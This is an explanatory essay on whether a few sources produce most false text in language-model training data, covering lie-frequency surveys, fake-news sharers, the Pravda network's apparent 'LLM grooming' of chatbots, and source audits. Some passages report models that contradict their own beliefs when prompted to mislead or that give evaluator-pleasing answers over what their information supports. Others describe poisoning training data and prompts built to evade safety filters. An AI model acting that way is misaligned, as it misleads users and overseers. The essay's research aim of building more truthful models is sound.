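# When a few sources tell most of the lies: filtering, reweighting and credibility signals in training truthful language models

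## What lies, false statements and sources mean for a language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text, much of it written by people and gathered from the internet. That text contains mistakes, myths and deliberate lies, which developers have to deal with if they want a model to give true answers. Checking each claim is hardly practical because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), leading models train on billions or trillions of examples.

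For *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours, and about 5% of them accounted for half of the lies reported. If false text is spread as unevenly across sources, a developer could judge the sources instead of each claim, and would have far fewer judgements to make. A source here means the person, account, website or network of websites that a text comes from.

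### Lies and falsehoods

A lie is a statement that someone believes is false and makes in order to mislead. A falsehood is an untrue statement, whether or not its author knows it is untrue. The philosopher Marsili writes in *Lying and Insincerity* that sincerity is "measured against the mind, not against the world".

Many false statements are not lies, because the people who make them believe them. A lecturer may write in a course handout, in good faith, that pupils learn better when teaching matches their visual, auditory or kinesthetic "learning style", a claim that education researchers class as a myth. *Educational neuromyths in higher education* reports that 90.7% of the Ecuadorian university teachers surveyed agreed with it. That sample does not represent all Ecuadorian faculty, but the belief is common elsewhere too. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* describes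 a review of 24 articles from 2012 to 2020, which put educators' average belief in myths about the brain at 52.1% and found no sign of decline.

A person can also lie by saying something true, though this is rarer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, but he tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there. On the traditional definition, Ibbieta lied even though his statement was true.

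Philosophers still disagree about what counts as a lie. Marsili reports growing agreement that a lie need not aim to deceive, and argues that insincerity comes in degrees, since a speaker may be only fairly sure that a statement is false. The definition here requires an intention to mislead because the survey evidence depends on it. Serota and colleagues told their respondents that a lie occurs whenever someone intentionally tries to mislead, counting true statements that leave out essential details. Their count therefore includes some statements that contain no falsehood and excludes honest mistakes.

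Training gives a language model the words of a text but not the author's beliefs, so a false claim does the same damage in a sincere handout as in a cynical hoax with identical wording. Lying still matters because it helps developers predict whether a source's other claims are false. A source that deceives on purpose will plausibly do it again on other subjects, while one honest error is weak evidence about the rest of a website.

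### How a model learns from text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows in the document and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that this token becomes a little more probable. The process then repeats across the whole collection. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that training maximises:

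$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here *D* is the collection of texts, *x* is one text of *T* tokens, *θ* is the model's weights, and *P* is the probability that the model gives to token *t* after seeing the tokens before it. No term in the formula refers to the world, so facts affect it only through what the texts contain.

Suppose, for example, that 70% of the passages about breaking a mirror go on to mention seven years of bad luck, and 30% mention only broken glass. If the model gives the superstition a probability *q*, its average penalty is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*). This is lowest, at about 0.61, when *q* = 0.7. A model that gave the superstition only a 10% chance would be more accurate about mirrors, but its average penalty would be about 1.64, so training would raise that probability towards 70%. *Why Language Models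 Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the optimal model for this objective is one whose outputs have exactly the distribution of the training text.

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model answered with an unhelpful remark about reflecting glass, and the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that the training objective favours because they are likely in the training text. In their tests, larger models gave more false answers, presumably because they imitated better. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *The MASK Benchmark* that still larger models have since reversed this trend on the same test.

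The training objective can itself favour correct statements over equally frequent false ones, but in one experiment the effect was modest and disappeared when the errors were systematic. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters (weights) gave the correct solution 59.0%. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, which amounts to no preference.

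Some false answers don't come from false text, so choosing sources more carefully would not prevent them. Kalai and colleagues prove that this kind of training produces errors even when the text contains no mistakes, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage of training.

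### The stages of training

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers collect and clean the text beforehand, which is the natural time to leave a source out. Pretraining produces a fluent, widely informed base model that tends to reproduce whatever patterns its text contained, "including harmful, biased, or otherwise undesirable forms of speech" (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026).

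Finetuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen texts or answers, typically requests followed by good replies. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes finetuning as shaping how a model responds more than giving it new abilities.

In training on human feedback, people compare several answers from the model and mark the better ones, rather than giving it text to copy. A second program, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers as those people would. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this step as turning comparative judgements into a learned objective. Developers then train the language model further, by trial and error, to give answers that score highly. For mathematics and code, they can often replace the human judgement with an automatic check of the result.

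Later training stages can undo part of what a model learned in pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that an early version of training with human feedback made models more truthful. Kalai and colleagues credit the later stages with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

But the people who compare answers are sources too. If they prefer a pleasing falsehood, the reward model learns to score it highly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines an idealised case in which a model performs as well as possible on its training objective however conditions change. It proves that if the evaluators make mistakes in a pattern the model can learn, every such model ends up giving the answers the evaluators would accept as true rather than those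 its own information supports. This can happen even if the feedback during training is flawless, as long as the evaluators would err on some questions that training never covered.

### Truthfulness and honesty in a model

The gap between lies and falsehoods reappears in the model's own output. Truthfulness is how far a model's statements are true. Honesty is how far they match what the model otherwise treats as true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, set out the strict versions in logical form, for every statement *S*:

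- truthful: if the system states *S*, then *S* is true;
- honest: if the system states *S*, then the system believes *S*.

If a system classifies a plane as a bird and reports a bird, its report is honest but untruthful. The same is true when a model that learned the learning-styles myth in pretraining repeats it to a teacher.

It is contentious to say that a computer program has beliefs, so researchers who measure honesty need a working definition. Ren and colleagues count a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief if its answers to related questions agree. They then ask about the same matter in a prompt that gives the model a reason to mislead, such as a request to draft a press statement, and check whether the model contradicts its belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but were no more honest, and if anything less. *The Singapore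 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) regards honesty as undefined in practice where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

Evans and colleagues preferred enforcing truthfulness over honesty, partly because an inspector can check a statement against the world without looking inside the system. They also noted that a system that gains from stating a falsehood can pass an honesty test if training has led it to believe the falsehood.

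Improving the sources of training text mainly affects a model's truthfulness. Better text should give the model more accurate beliefs, but it may not stop the model from contradicting them when a prompt leads it to, so the model could still be dishonest even if the developer removed every dishonest website from the training data.

### Acting on sources instead of claims

Evans and colleagues list filtering training text for truthfulness among the ways to make models more truthful. Filtering by source would remove more false text for the same loss of data if a few sources held much of it. Suppose a collection has 100,000 pages from 1,000 websites of equal size, and 4,000 of the pages are false. If the worst 50 sites hold half of the false pages, dropping those sites removes 5% of the text, including 3,000 sound pages, and cuts the false share from 4% to about 2.1%. If the false pages are spread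 evenly, dropping any 50 sites removes just as much text but leaves the false share at 4%.

A trainer who knows which sources are bad has three main options. Source filtering leaves out everything from sources the trainer judges unreliable. Reweighting keeps a source but makes its text count for less in training, or makes text from better sources count for more. Credibility signals are features such as a web address, a label or a style of writing, from which the model can infer how far to trust a text.

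This approach depends on three conditions. A few sources must produce most of the false statements in text, just as a few people tell most of the lies. The trainer must be able to identify those sources, and treating them differently in training must change what the model does.

None of these assumptions is safe. The survey counted lies that people remembered telling to family, friends, colleagues and strangers in one day, whereas a training collection consists of pages, and other websites may copy one invented story a thousand times. People also repeat falsehoods they sincerely believe. A myth that half of all teachers accept will turn up on many otherwise decent sites, so falsehoods could be widespread even if a few sources tell most of the lies.

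Sources that often lie are hard to identify because a text doesn't show whether its writer meant to deceive. The trainer has to work from falsehoods already detected or from someone else's ratings, and many sources mix good material with bad.

As for the last condition, the mirror example shows that removing false text can leave an answer unchanged. Suppose half of the bad-luck passages come from a few unreliable sites, and the trainer removes all of those passages. The superstition's share of the remaining passages falls from 70% to 54%. It is still the most probable continuation, so a model that always picks the most probable one will still warn of seven years of bad luck.

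## How unevenly people lie, and how well this is measured

The claim that about 5% of people tell half of all lies comes from a single American survey. Later studies in several countries also found that lying is uneven, but to different degrees. Depending on the sample, the most frequent liars, about 5% of people, tell between a fifth and a half of the lies. Most of these figures are based on people's own reports of how often they lied in a single day.

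### The American survey

In April 2008 Serota and colleagues placed their question about lying in a commercial online survey, between questions on cat litter and water softeners. For each of five groups of people they might have lied to, respondents entered the number of lies they had told face to face and the number they had told by phone, in writing or online. The researchers then added up each respondent's ten numbers.

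They analysed 998 answers, having dropped one person who reported 134 lies and one who reported none. The mean was 1.65 lies, which fits the older and much-repeated claim that people lie once or twice a day. Few respondents resembled that average, though. The median was 0, because 59.9% reported no lies at all. The other 400 people told 1,646 lies, and the 53 most frequent liars, 5.3% of the sample, averaged 15.61 each. Their share of the total was therefore

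$$\frac{53 \times 15.61}{1646} \approx \frac{827}{1646} \approx 50\%$$

The top 1% alone told 22.7%.

Among people who reported any lies, the number who reported *x* lies roughly followed the curve *y* = 152*x*^(−1.209), which gives about 152 people with one lie, 66 with two and 9 with ten. The curve falls smoothly, with no gap between ordinary liars and prolific ones.

### Where prolific lying begins

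*A Few Prolific Liars* (Serota and Levine, 2014) used a British survey to set a cut-off. The Science Museum in London had commissioned the survey for an exhibition, and 2,980 adults chose how many "little white lies" and how many "big lies" they told on an average day. The options ran from 0 to 5 and then in steps of five up to "25+". Respondents reported a mean of 2.08 lies a day, counting both kinds.

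Serota and Levine compared these answers with a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events happen when they occur at a fixed average rate. If everyone told *λ* lies a day on average, the chance that a person told exactly *k* lies on a given day would be

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the index of dispersion, *D* (the variance divided by the mean), should be about 1 if the distribution fits. For the whole British sample *D* was about 6, far higher than it would be if everyone lied at the same rate.

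The researchers then removed the highest counts step by step until *D* fell to about 1. It reached 0.97 when only people with 0 to 4 lies remained, so they classed the 289 people with five or more as prolific liars. These people made up 9.7% of the sample and averaged 9.18 lies a day, against 1.31 for everyone else. By those figures, they told about 43% of the lies.

The same procedure on the American data put the cut-off at three lies a day. By that standard, 168 of the 998 Americans were prolific liars, and they told about 80% of the lies. Someone who tells four lies a day would count as prolific under the American cut-off but not under the British one.

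Serota and Levine conclude that prolific liars are a distinct population. Their procedure can't show this, because it finds a cut-off in any data where *D* starts above 1. Suppose a researcher keeps trimming until only people who told no lies or one lie remain. If a fraction *p* of them told one lie, the mean is *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so *D* is 1 − *p*, which is below 1. *D* must therefore pass 1 at some point during the trimming, even if people's rates of lying differ only by small degrees. A trainer who ranks sources from worst to best may also have to draw a line where the data contain no natural break.

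The British survey is more informative about which lies frequent liars tell. Prolific liars told about 5.5 times as many white lies as other people, but 19 times as many big ones (2.86 a day against 0.15). Those averages imply that the prolific liars, a tenth of the sample, told about two-thirds of the big lies and under 40% of the white ones. About 80% of all the lies were white lies, such as praise for an unwanted gift. If big lies are more likely to end up in published text and do damage there, the overall figure may understate how concentrated the lies that matter for training are. This reading is tentative because the survey did not define a big lie for its respondents.

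### Other samples, and a theory

Daiku, Serota and Levine (2021) found a similar skew in Japan. For *A few prolific liars in Japan*, they put a translation of the American question to students at two Japanese universities. Of the 305 students whose answers they kept, 11.1% reported six or more lies, and this group told 59.3% of the total (536 of 904). To check whether guessing might explain the pattern, the researchers repeated the count without the 153 students who had little confidence in their answers. Among the rest, 7.2% told 47.2% of the lies.

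Scientific American reported that in a Dutch survey of more than 500 psychology students, 5% told 40% of the lies. In *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, Verigin, Meijer and colleagues (2019) recruited 194 people, mostly Americans, through a website that pays for small online tasks. Six of them told 38.5% of the lies. The paper describes the six as less than 1% of participants, but they were about 3%. Its figures also imply that the six reported about 20 lies each, the highest answer anyone gave, which suggests that they gave round estimates rather than careful counts.

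More recent surveys also find a skew, though not always as steep. Markowitz (2025), in *From vulnerability to duplicity*, asked 784 students at Michigan State University how often they lie on an average day. They reported a mean of 2.89 white lies and 0.69 big ones, and most told only a few. In *Exploring lie frequency and emotional experiences of deceptive decision-making in autistic adults*, autistic participants reported a mean of 1.84 lies in the past 24 hours and non-autistic participants 2.15, a difference that could be due to chance. The index of dispersion works out at about 2.7 for the autistic group and 2.4 for the non-autistic group, compared with 12 for the American survey.

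Levine's truth-default theory predicts this pattern in every culture. It holds that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. This habit serves them well only where lies are uncommon, so it could have evolved only in societies where most people are honest most of the time. The theory also holds that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. That claim needs separate evidence, because lies could be rare but evenly distributed across people. Daiku and colleagues cite support from the United States, Britain, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel as well as Japan. Six countries are a narrow base for a universal claim, particularly when several of the samples consist of students.

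### One day or many

A one-day count makes lying look more uneven than it is. Someone who lies three times a week will often have nothing to report on the survey day, while someone who tells unusually many lies that day will look like a habitual liar. In two diary studies that DePaulo and colleagues published in 1996, about 95% of participants recorded at least one lie within a week.

Chance alone could not have produced the American result, however. If all 998 people had lied at the same average rate of 1.65 lies a day, about 19% would have told no lies on the day of the survey, according to the Poisson formula, and the top 5.3% would have told about 15% of the lies. In the survey, 59.9% told no lies and the top 5.3% told 50% of the lies.

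Serota and colleagues checked the older diary studies for the same skew. In the 1996 study, 77 students recorded 1,058 lies in a week, and the seven most frequent liars (about 9% of the students) told 26.2% of the lies. In two smaller diary studies by George and Robb, the top three people (about 12% of each sample) told 26.9% and 26.3% of the lies. Lying was unevenly distributed in all three studies, but far less so than in the national survey.

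The researchers also gave their one-day question to 225 American students in class. The mean was 2.34 lies, and the 13 most frequent liars told 22.4% of the total. Most of those who reported no lies that day said they had lied within the past week, so 92.4% of the students had reported lying within a week. Serota and colleagues argue that this resolves the apparent conflict with the diaries, because a one-day survey records people who lie less than once a day as telling no lies.

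That explains the many zeros, but not why the students' lies were so much less concentrated than those in the national sample when both groups answered for a single day. Sample size may be part of the reason, because extreme liars are rare and a small sample can easily miss them. The highest count was 21 lies in the largest class of students and between 6 and 10 in the three smallest. The researchers had also excluded two students with outlying answers.

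| Sample | People | Period | Most frequent liars | Their share of lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Serota and colleagues) | 998 | one day | 5.3% | 50% |
| US students (Serota and colleagues) | 225 | one day | 5.8% | 22% |
| Dutch students (Scientific American) | over 500 | one day | 5% | 40% |
| Online workers (Verigin and colleagues) | 194 | one day | 3% | 39% |
| Japanese students (Daiku and colleagues) | 305 | one day | 11% | 59% |
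| UK adults (Serota and Levine) | 2,980 | average day | 9.7% | 43% |
| US student diaries, 1996 (Serota and colleagues) | 77 | one week | 9% | 26% |

The range affects how much source filtering helps. In the earlier example of 1,000 websites, the worst 5% held half of the false pages, and dropping them cut the false share of the collection from 4% to about 2.1%. If those sites held only 22% of the false pages, as in the student survey, dropping them would remove the same amount of text but cut the false share only to about 3.3%.

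The longest record comes from Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan, who asked 632 people to report their lies every day for 91 days. The participants reported 116,366 lies, almost 90% of them white lies. About three-quarters of the participants told between zero and two lies a day, according to UAB News (2021), the news service of Levine's university. About 6% averaged more than six, and the top 1% told more than 15. The whole group told about 1,280 lies a day. If everyone reported every day, the 38 or so people in that 6% told at least 22% of the lies, and probably more, because this calculation assumes the lowest rates that fit the reported figures.

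With three months of reports, the researchers could also separate habitual liars from people who lied heavily only on some days. Stable differences between people explained about 58% of the variation in daily lie counts, and the other 42% came from the same person lying more on some days than on others. beSpacific describes a further 6% of participants whose average was low but who had days of much heavier lying. Markowitz, Hancock and colleagues (2023) likewise write in *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* that identifying prolific lying on one occasion is a different task from identifying prolific liars.

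The 58% figure gives an idea of how much evidence it takes to judge a person. If good and bad days come independently, averaging over *n* days divides the day-to-day part by *n*. For a week, the share of variation that reflects stable differences is

$$\frac{0.58}{0.58 + 0.42/7} \approx 0.91$$

One day's count is therefore an unreliable measure of how often someone lies, but a week's average is fairly good. If websites and accounts vary similarly, a trainer should check several items from each source before rejecting it.

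### Whether people are honest about their lying

All of these studies rely on people's own reports of how often they lie. Some people probably hide their lies by answering zero, which would make the skew look larger than it is. If each of the 598 Americans who reported no lies had actually told one, the total would rise from 1,646 to 2,244, and the share told by the top 53 people would fall from 50% to 37%.

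Some respondents may exaggerate or joke about how often they lie. Daiku and colleagues excluded a student who reported more than 10,000 lies in a day, but they kept one who reported 150. That answer supplied a sixth of all the lies in the sample. Without it, the most frequent liars' share of the lies drops from 59% to 51%.

Serota and colleagues reply that people admit more on a form they fill in alone than to an interviewer, and that their introduction to the questions described lies in neutral terms. They also asked the students how many lies other people had told them in the past 24 hours. The students reported an average of 2.79, somewhat above the 2.34 they admitted telling, and the answers were similarly skewed. This is a weak check, since the students could count only the lies they had noticed or suspected.

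Comparing what people report with what they do is a better test. In *Being honest about dishonesty*, Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere (2014) surveyed people about their lying, then had some respondents roll a die in private, knowing they could gain money by misreporting the result. People who had reported more lies also reported higher rolls, and Serota and Levine give the correlation as 0.39. The University of Amsterdam's *Many liars prove honest about their dishonesty* (2013) reports that frequent liars scored higher on psychopathic traits, and so may have had no trouble admitting their lies.

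The link was much weaker in a larger sample. Markowitz gave the 784 Michigan students two minutes to solve eight scrambled words. Three had no solution, so a student who claimed to have solved one of those was counted as cheating. The correlation between cheating and self-reported big lies was 0.149, so each accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. For white lies the correlation was 0.03, which is not distinguishable from zero.

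A short puzzle with a cheating score from 0 to 3 is a crude measure, so even honest reports of lying might not match it closely. Cheating on a word game also differs from deceiving a friend. But Markowitz found a far stronger correlation, 0.63, between the number of white lies students said they told and the number they thought other people told. Frequent liars may really expect more lying from others. Some students may also just write larger numbers than others, which would mean that part of the skew in these surveys has nothing to do with lying. The surveys show that lying is uneven more reliably than they identify who lies most.

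### Many small cheats

Experiments that measure cheating directly have found the opposite. In NPR's *The truth about why we lie, cheat and steal* (2012), the psychologist Dan Ariely described tests on about 30,000 people. A dozen or so big cheats took about $150 in total, while about 18,000 small cheats took a couple of dollars each, or $36,000 in total. On these figures, the big cheats caused less than 1% of the losses, so removing them would have made almost no difference.

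In Ariely's favourite version of the experiment, participants had five minutes to solve 20 simple maths problems, for $1 per correct answer. They counted their correct answers, put the sheet through a shredder and reported their score. The shredder destroyed only the edges of the page, so the researchers could check the real scores. People typically solved four problems and reported six. *The Dishonesty of Honest People* proposes that people cheat only as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest.

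Ariely gave the totals in an interview, and journals have since retracted several papers on dishonesty, including one he co-wrote. The experiment's design also limited how uneven the cheating could be. Someone who solved four problems could steal at most $16, and only once. The survey respondents had a whole day to lie, so one could tell 50 times as many lies as another.

Other laboratory studies also find that most people lie less than they could, but their methods often can't show how the lying is distributed. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond) combined 429 experiments in which more than 44,000 people in 47 countries were paid according to a private result they reported, such as a die roll. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Because the researchers could not tell whether any one report was false, this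 average could come from a quarter of people lying as much as possible or from everyone lying a little.

How much people lie depends on their circumstances as well as their character. In *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig analysed 565 experiments of several kinds and found that the amount of cheating depended on the type of task. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, Hertwig concludes that dishonesty is "not simply an individual characteristic" but interacts with the situation.

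*The science of honesty*, a 2025 review by Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, reports that many people refuse to tell a single lie even for €150, and that those who do cheat usually cheat less than they could. It also reports that personality traits predict how consistently a person lies over time. When two people had to lie together to gain, about a fifth of the 2,716 participants lied as much as they could. According to the review, most of this research covers people acting alone with no risk of punishment, which is unlike most lying in ordinary life.

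The surveys and the experiments can both be right, because the surveys measure how often people lie and the experiments measure whether they lie when given one chance. Many people will lie a little when they have the chance, while a few lie repeatedly. A website can publish any number of false pages, so in that respect it is more like a person recording their lies in a diary than a participant reporting a single score.

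## Finding the dishonest sources in a training corpus

Most of the lies that people report in surveys never appear on a website, so a skew among liars doesn't guarantee a similar skew in a training corpus, the text that a language model learns from. Studies of social media are more relevant, and they find an even steeper skew, with well under 1% of users sharing most of the links to false-news sites. But these studies don't count false statements in a training corpus, so a trainer who wants to know how concentrated falsehoods are there has to measure it.

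### Who shares false news

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched US voter records to 16,442 Twitter accounts and collected their tweets from August to early December 2016. About 16 of the accounts (0.1%) made 79.8% of the shares of links to fake news sites. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 voters during the next presidential election and found that 2,107 of them (0.3%) made 80% of such shares.

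Part of this skew arises because the heaviest sharers post more about everything. In 2016 the top 1% of people who shared political links made 49% of all political shares and 82% of the fake ones. The 2,107 supersharers of 2020 each posted an average of 15.9 links to political news a day, 2.8 of which led to fake news sites. Removing all their posts would therefore remove nearly five other political links for every fake one.

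It is also unclear whether the supersharers meant to mislead anyone, so "prolific sharers" describes them better than "prolific liars". About three-quarters of their tweets were retweets, and Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found no sign that most supersharers used automation.

Seven sites also supplied over half of all exposures to fake news, meaning links that could have appeared in a panel member's feed. Grinberg and colleagues sorted 300 false-news sites into three classes, and in each class 5% of the sites accounted for more than half of the exposures. These shares don't carry over directly to a training corpus, because a page that a million people see may appear there only once.

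Both studies also classified publishers rather than individual stories. A link to a listed site counted as fake news even if the article was accurate, and a false story in a mainstream newspaper never counted. So the studies can show how unevenly people share links to unreliable sites, but not what proportion of all false statements comes from those sites.

### The Pravda network

A site with few readers can still supply a lot of training text. The Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. That is about 66 articles per site per day. The network republishes Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources and writes nothing original, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to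 manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks misinformation, identified 207 provably false claims in the network's output.

Researchers disagree about how much this affects chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) recounts that in February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. The group named the tactic "LLM grooming". A month later NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

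Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin disinformation, running each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. Almost all the citations came from narrow prompts that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers blame "data voids", topics on which reputable outlets have published little, so a chatbot searching the web finds mainly bad sources. They also criticise NewsGuard for using prompts designed to evade safety filters and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

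More recent tests suggest that data voids, topics that mainstream outlets have barely covered, are a serious weakness. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, when asked about such topics, each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian organisation. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The range from 5% to 70% probably reflects the choice of questions more than differences between the models.

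These results mostly concern retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up web pages while answering. A page can influence an answer this way without having been in the training text, so the tests can't establish whether Pravda articles changed what any model learned. NewsGuard, as quoted by Meduza, refers to "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy makes the stronger claim that the content enters the training data of major chatbots.

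There is better evidence that Russian operators intend to influence models. Bloomberg obtained 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the documents describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots with Wikipedia-style sites and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The company set up at least three of the Wikipedia-style sites before the hosting provider blocked them.

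Reputable publishers may be increasing the share of misinformation in training data by blocking AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Websites use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports that 60.0% of reputable news sites shut out at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Suppose that 90 of every 100 news pages come from reputable sites and 10 from misinformation sites, and that all the restrictive sites shut out the same crawler. If that crawler obeys, it collects 36 reputable pages and about 9 misinformation pages, which raises the misinformation sites' share from 10% to about 20%.

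### Why a few liars may not supply most false text

Most false text could come from people who aren't lying, such as teachers who repeat the learning-styles myth in handouts and on school websites. The lies people report telling are mostly white lies, which they rarely publish.

Copying complicates the count further. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes how a false story can spread through fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it. Suppose one site invents a story and 99 others copy it. Counting by origin attributes all 100 false pages to one source, while counting by site attributes 1% of them to each. So the false pages in the same corpus can look extremely concentrated or spread perfectly evenly, depending on what the trainer treats as a source.

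### Auditing a corpus

The trainer first has to decide whether to judge authors, sites or networks. Judging authors makes sense on a forum with thousands of writers, because an average for the whole site would hide the differences between them. It is better to judge the 150 Pravda sites as one network, because judging them separately would take 150 samples instead of one and would treat copies of the same article as independent evidence.

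Small units also leave too little text to judge. For *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google extracted simple facts from over two billion web pages, and 74% of the web addresses yielded fewer than five each. They therefore pooled small pages with others from the same site until the group held enough facts.

The trainer then draws a random sample of factual claims from each source and has people check them. The sample should not come from claims that fact-checkers have already examined, since fact-checkers tend to pick suspicious ones. The fraction of sampled claims that turn out to be false is an estimate of the source's false rate, *r*. If source *s* contains *N* claims in total, the share of falsehoods that comes from the worst 5% of sources is

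$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{s \in \text{worst } 5\%} N_s r_s}{\sum_{\text{all } s} N_s r_s}$$

Ranking sources by the share of their claims that are false doesn't account for their size. A forum with a million claims, 3% of them false, contributes 30,000 falsehoods, while a hoax site with 1,000 claims contributes at most 1,000, yet the ranking puts the hoax site first.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sources with 1,000 claims each. In 50 of the sources, 40% of the claims are false, and in the other 950, 2% are. The 50 bad sources contain 50 × 400 = 20,000 false claims, and the rest contain 950 × 20 = 19,000. In total, 3.9% of the claims in the corpus are false, and the worst 5% of sources contain 51% of the false claims.

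The trainer doesn't know these rates, but checks 50 claims from each source and flags any source with five or more false ones. A bad source should have about 20 false claims in its sample, so the audit is almost certain to catch all 50. A sound source should have about one. The chance that it has five or more is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.02^k\, 0.98^{50-k} \approx 0.0032$$

so the audit wrongly flags about 3 of the 950. The price is 50,000 checks. Checking fewer claims per source costs less but produces more mistakes, unless the trainer spends the extra checks only where the first few claims give reason to.

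| Audit | Checks | Bad sources missed | Sound sources flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims per source, flag at 2 false | 10,000 | about 2 | about 15 |
| 50 claims per source, flag at 5 false | 50,000 | almost none | about 3 |
| 10 claims, then 40 more if any is false, flag at 5 false | about 19,000 | fewer than 1 | about 2 |

Real sources are unlikely to fall so neatly into two groups. The 50-claim audit has about a 57% chance of flagging a source that is wrong 10% of the time, so it can't reliably classify sources that fall between the two groups.

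An audit can also find a skew where none exists. Suppose all 1,000 sources have the same false rate, 3.9%. By chance, some will still have more false claims in their samples than others. If the trainer uses the same samples to rank the sources and to compute the worst sources' share of the falsehoods, the "worst" 5% will seem to hold about 13% of them instead of 5%. To avoid this, the trainer can rank the sources on one sample and measure their share on another.

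The second sample should ideally come from a later period, because that also tests whether the bad sources stay bad. If the worst 5% of sources in one year produce a similar share of the falsehoods in the next, the ranking is useful for text that nobody has checked. If their share falls towards 5%, the first ranking mostly reflected chance or a temporary lapse. New sites need their own audit because they have no earlier record.

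### Using expert ratings

Ratings from outside organisations are an easier starting point. NewsGuard rates news sites as reliable or unreliable, and researchers often treat its ratings as the correct answers. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), for instance, compares language models' verdicts on 2,302 English-language news sites with NewsGuard's. NewsGuard rated 1,196 of the sites reliable and 1,106 unreliable. The split is nearly even because of how the researchers chose the sites, so it doesn't show what proportion of sites on the web are unreliable.

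The main limitation of ratings is their coverage. The Google study's pages came from 26 million websites, over 10,000 times as many as in that comparison. Ratings also mostly cover news publishers, but many false statements about health, history or education appear elsewhere.

A program might extend the ratings to sites that nobody has rated. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) sets up a test of this with 25,141 articles from 300 sites, divided equally between high, medium and low credibility according to the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check. A language model could do well on the test by recognising a well-known site and recalling its reputation, so the researchers included 60 sites with articles that the models had not seen in training. Given only the text of the articles, Llama 3.3 couldn't identify these sites. But politics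 and current affairs made up 59% of the articles, so success on this test would not show that the method works for, say, medical advice.

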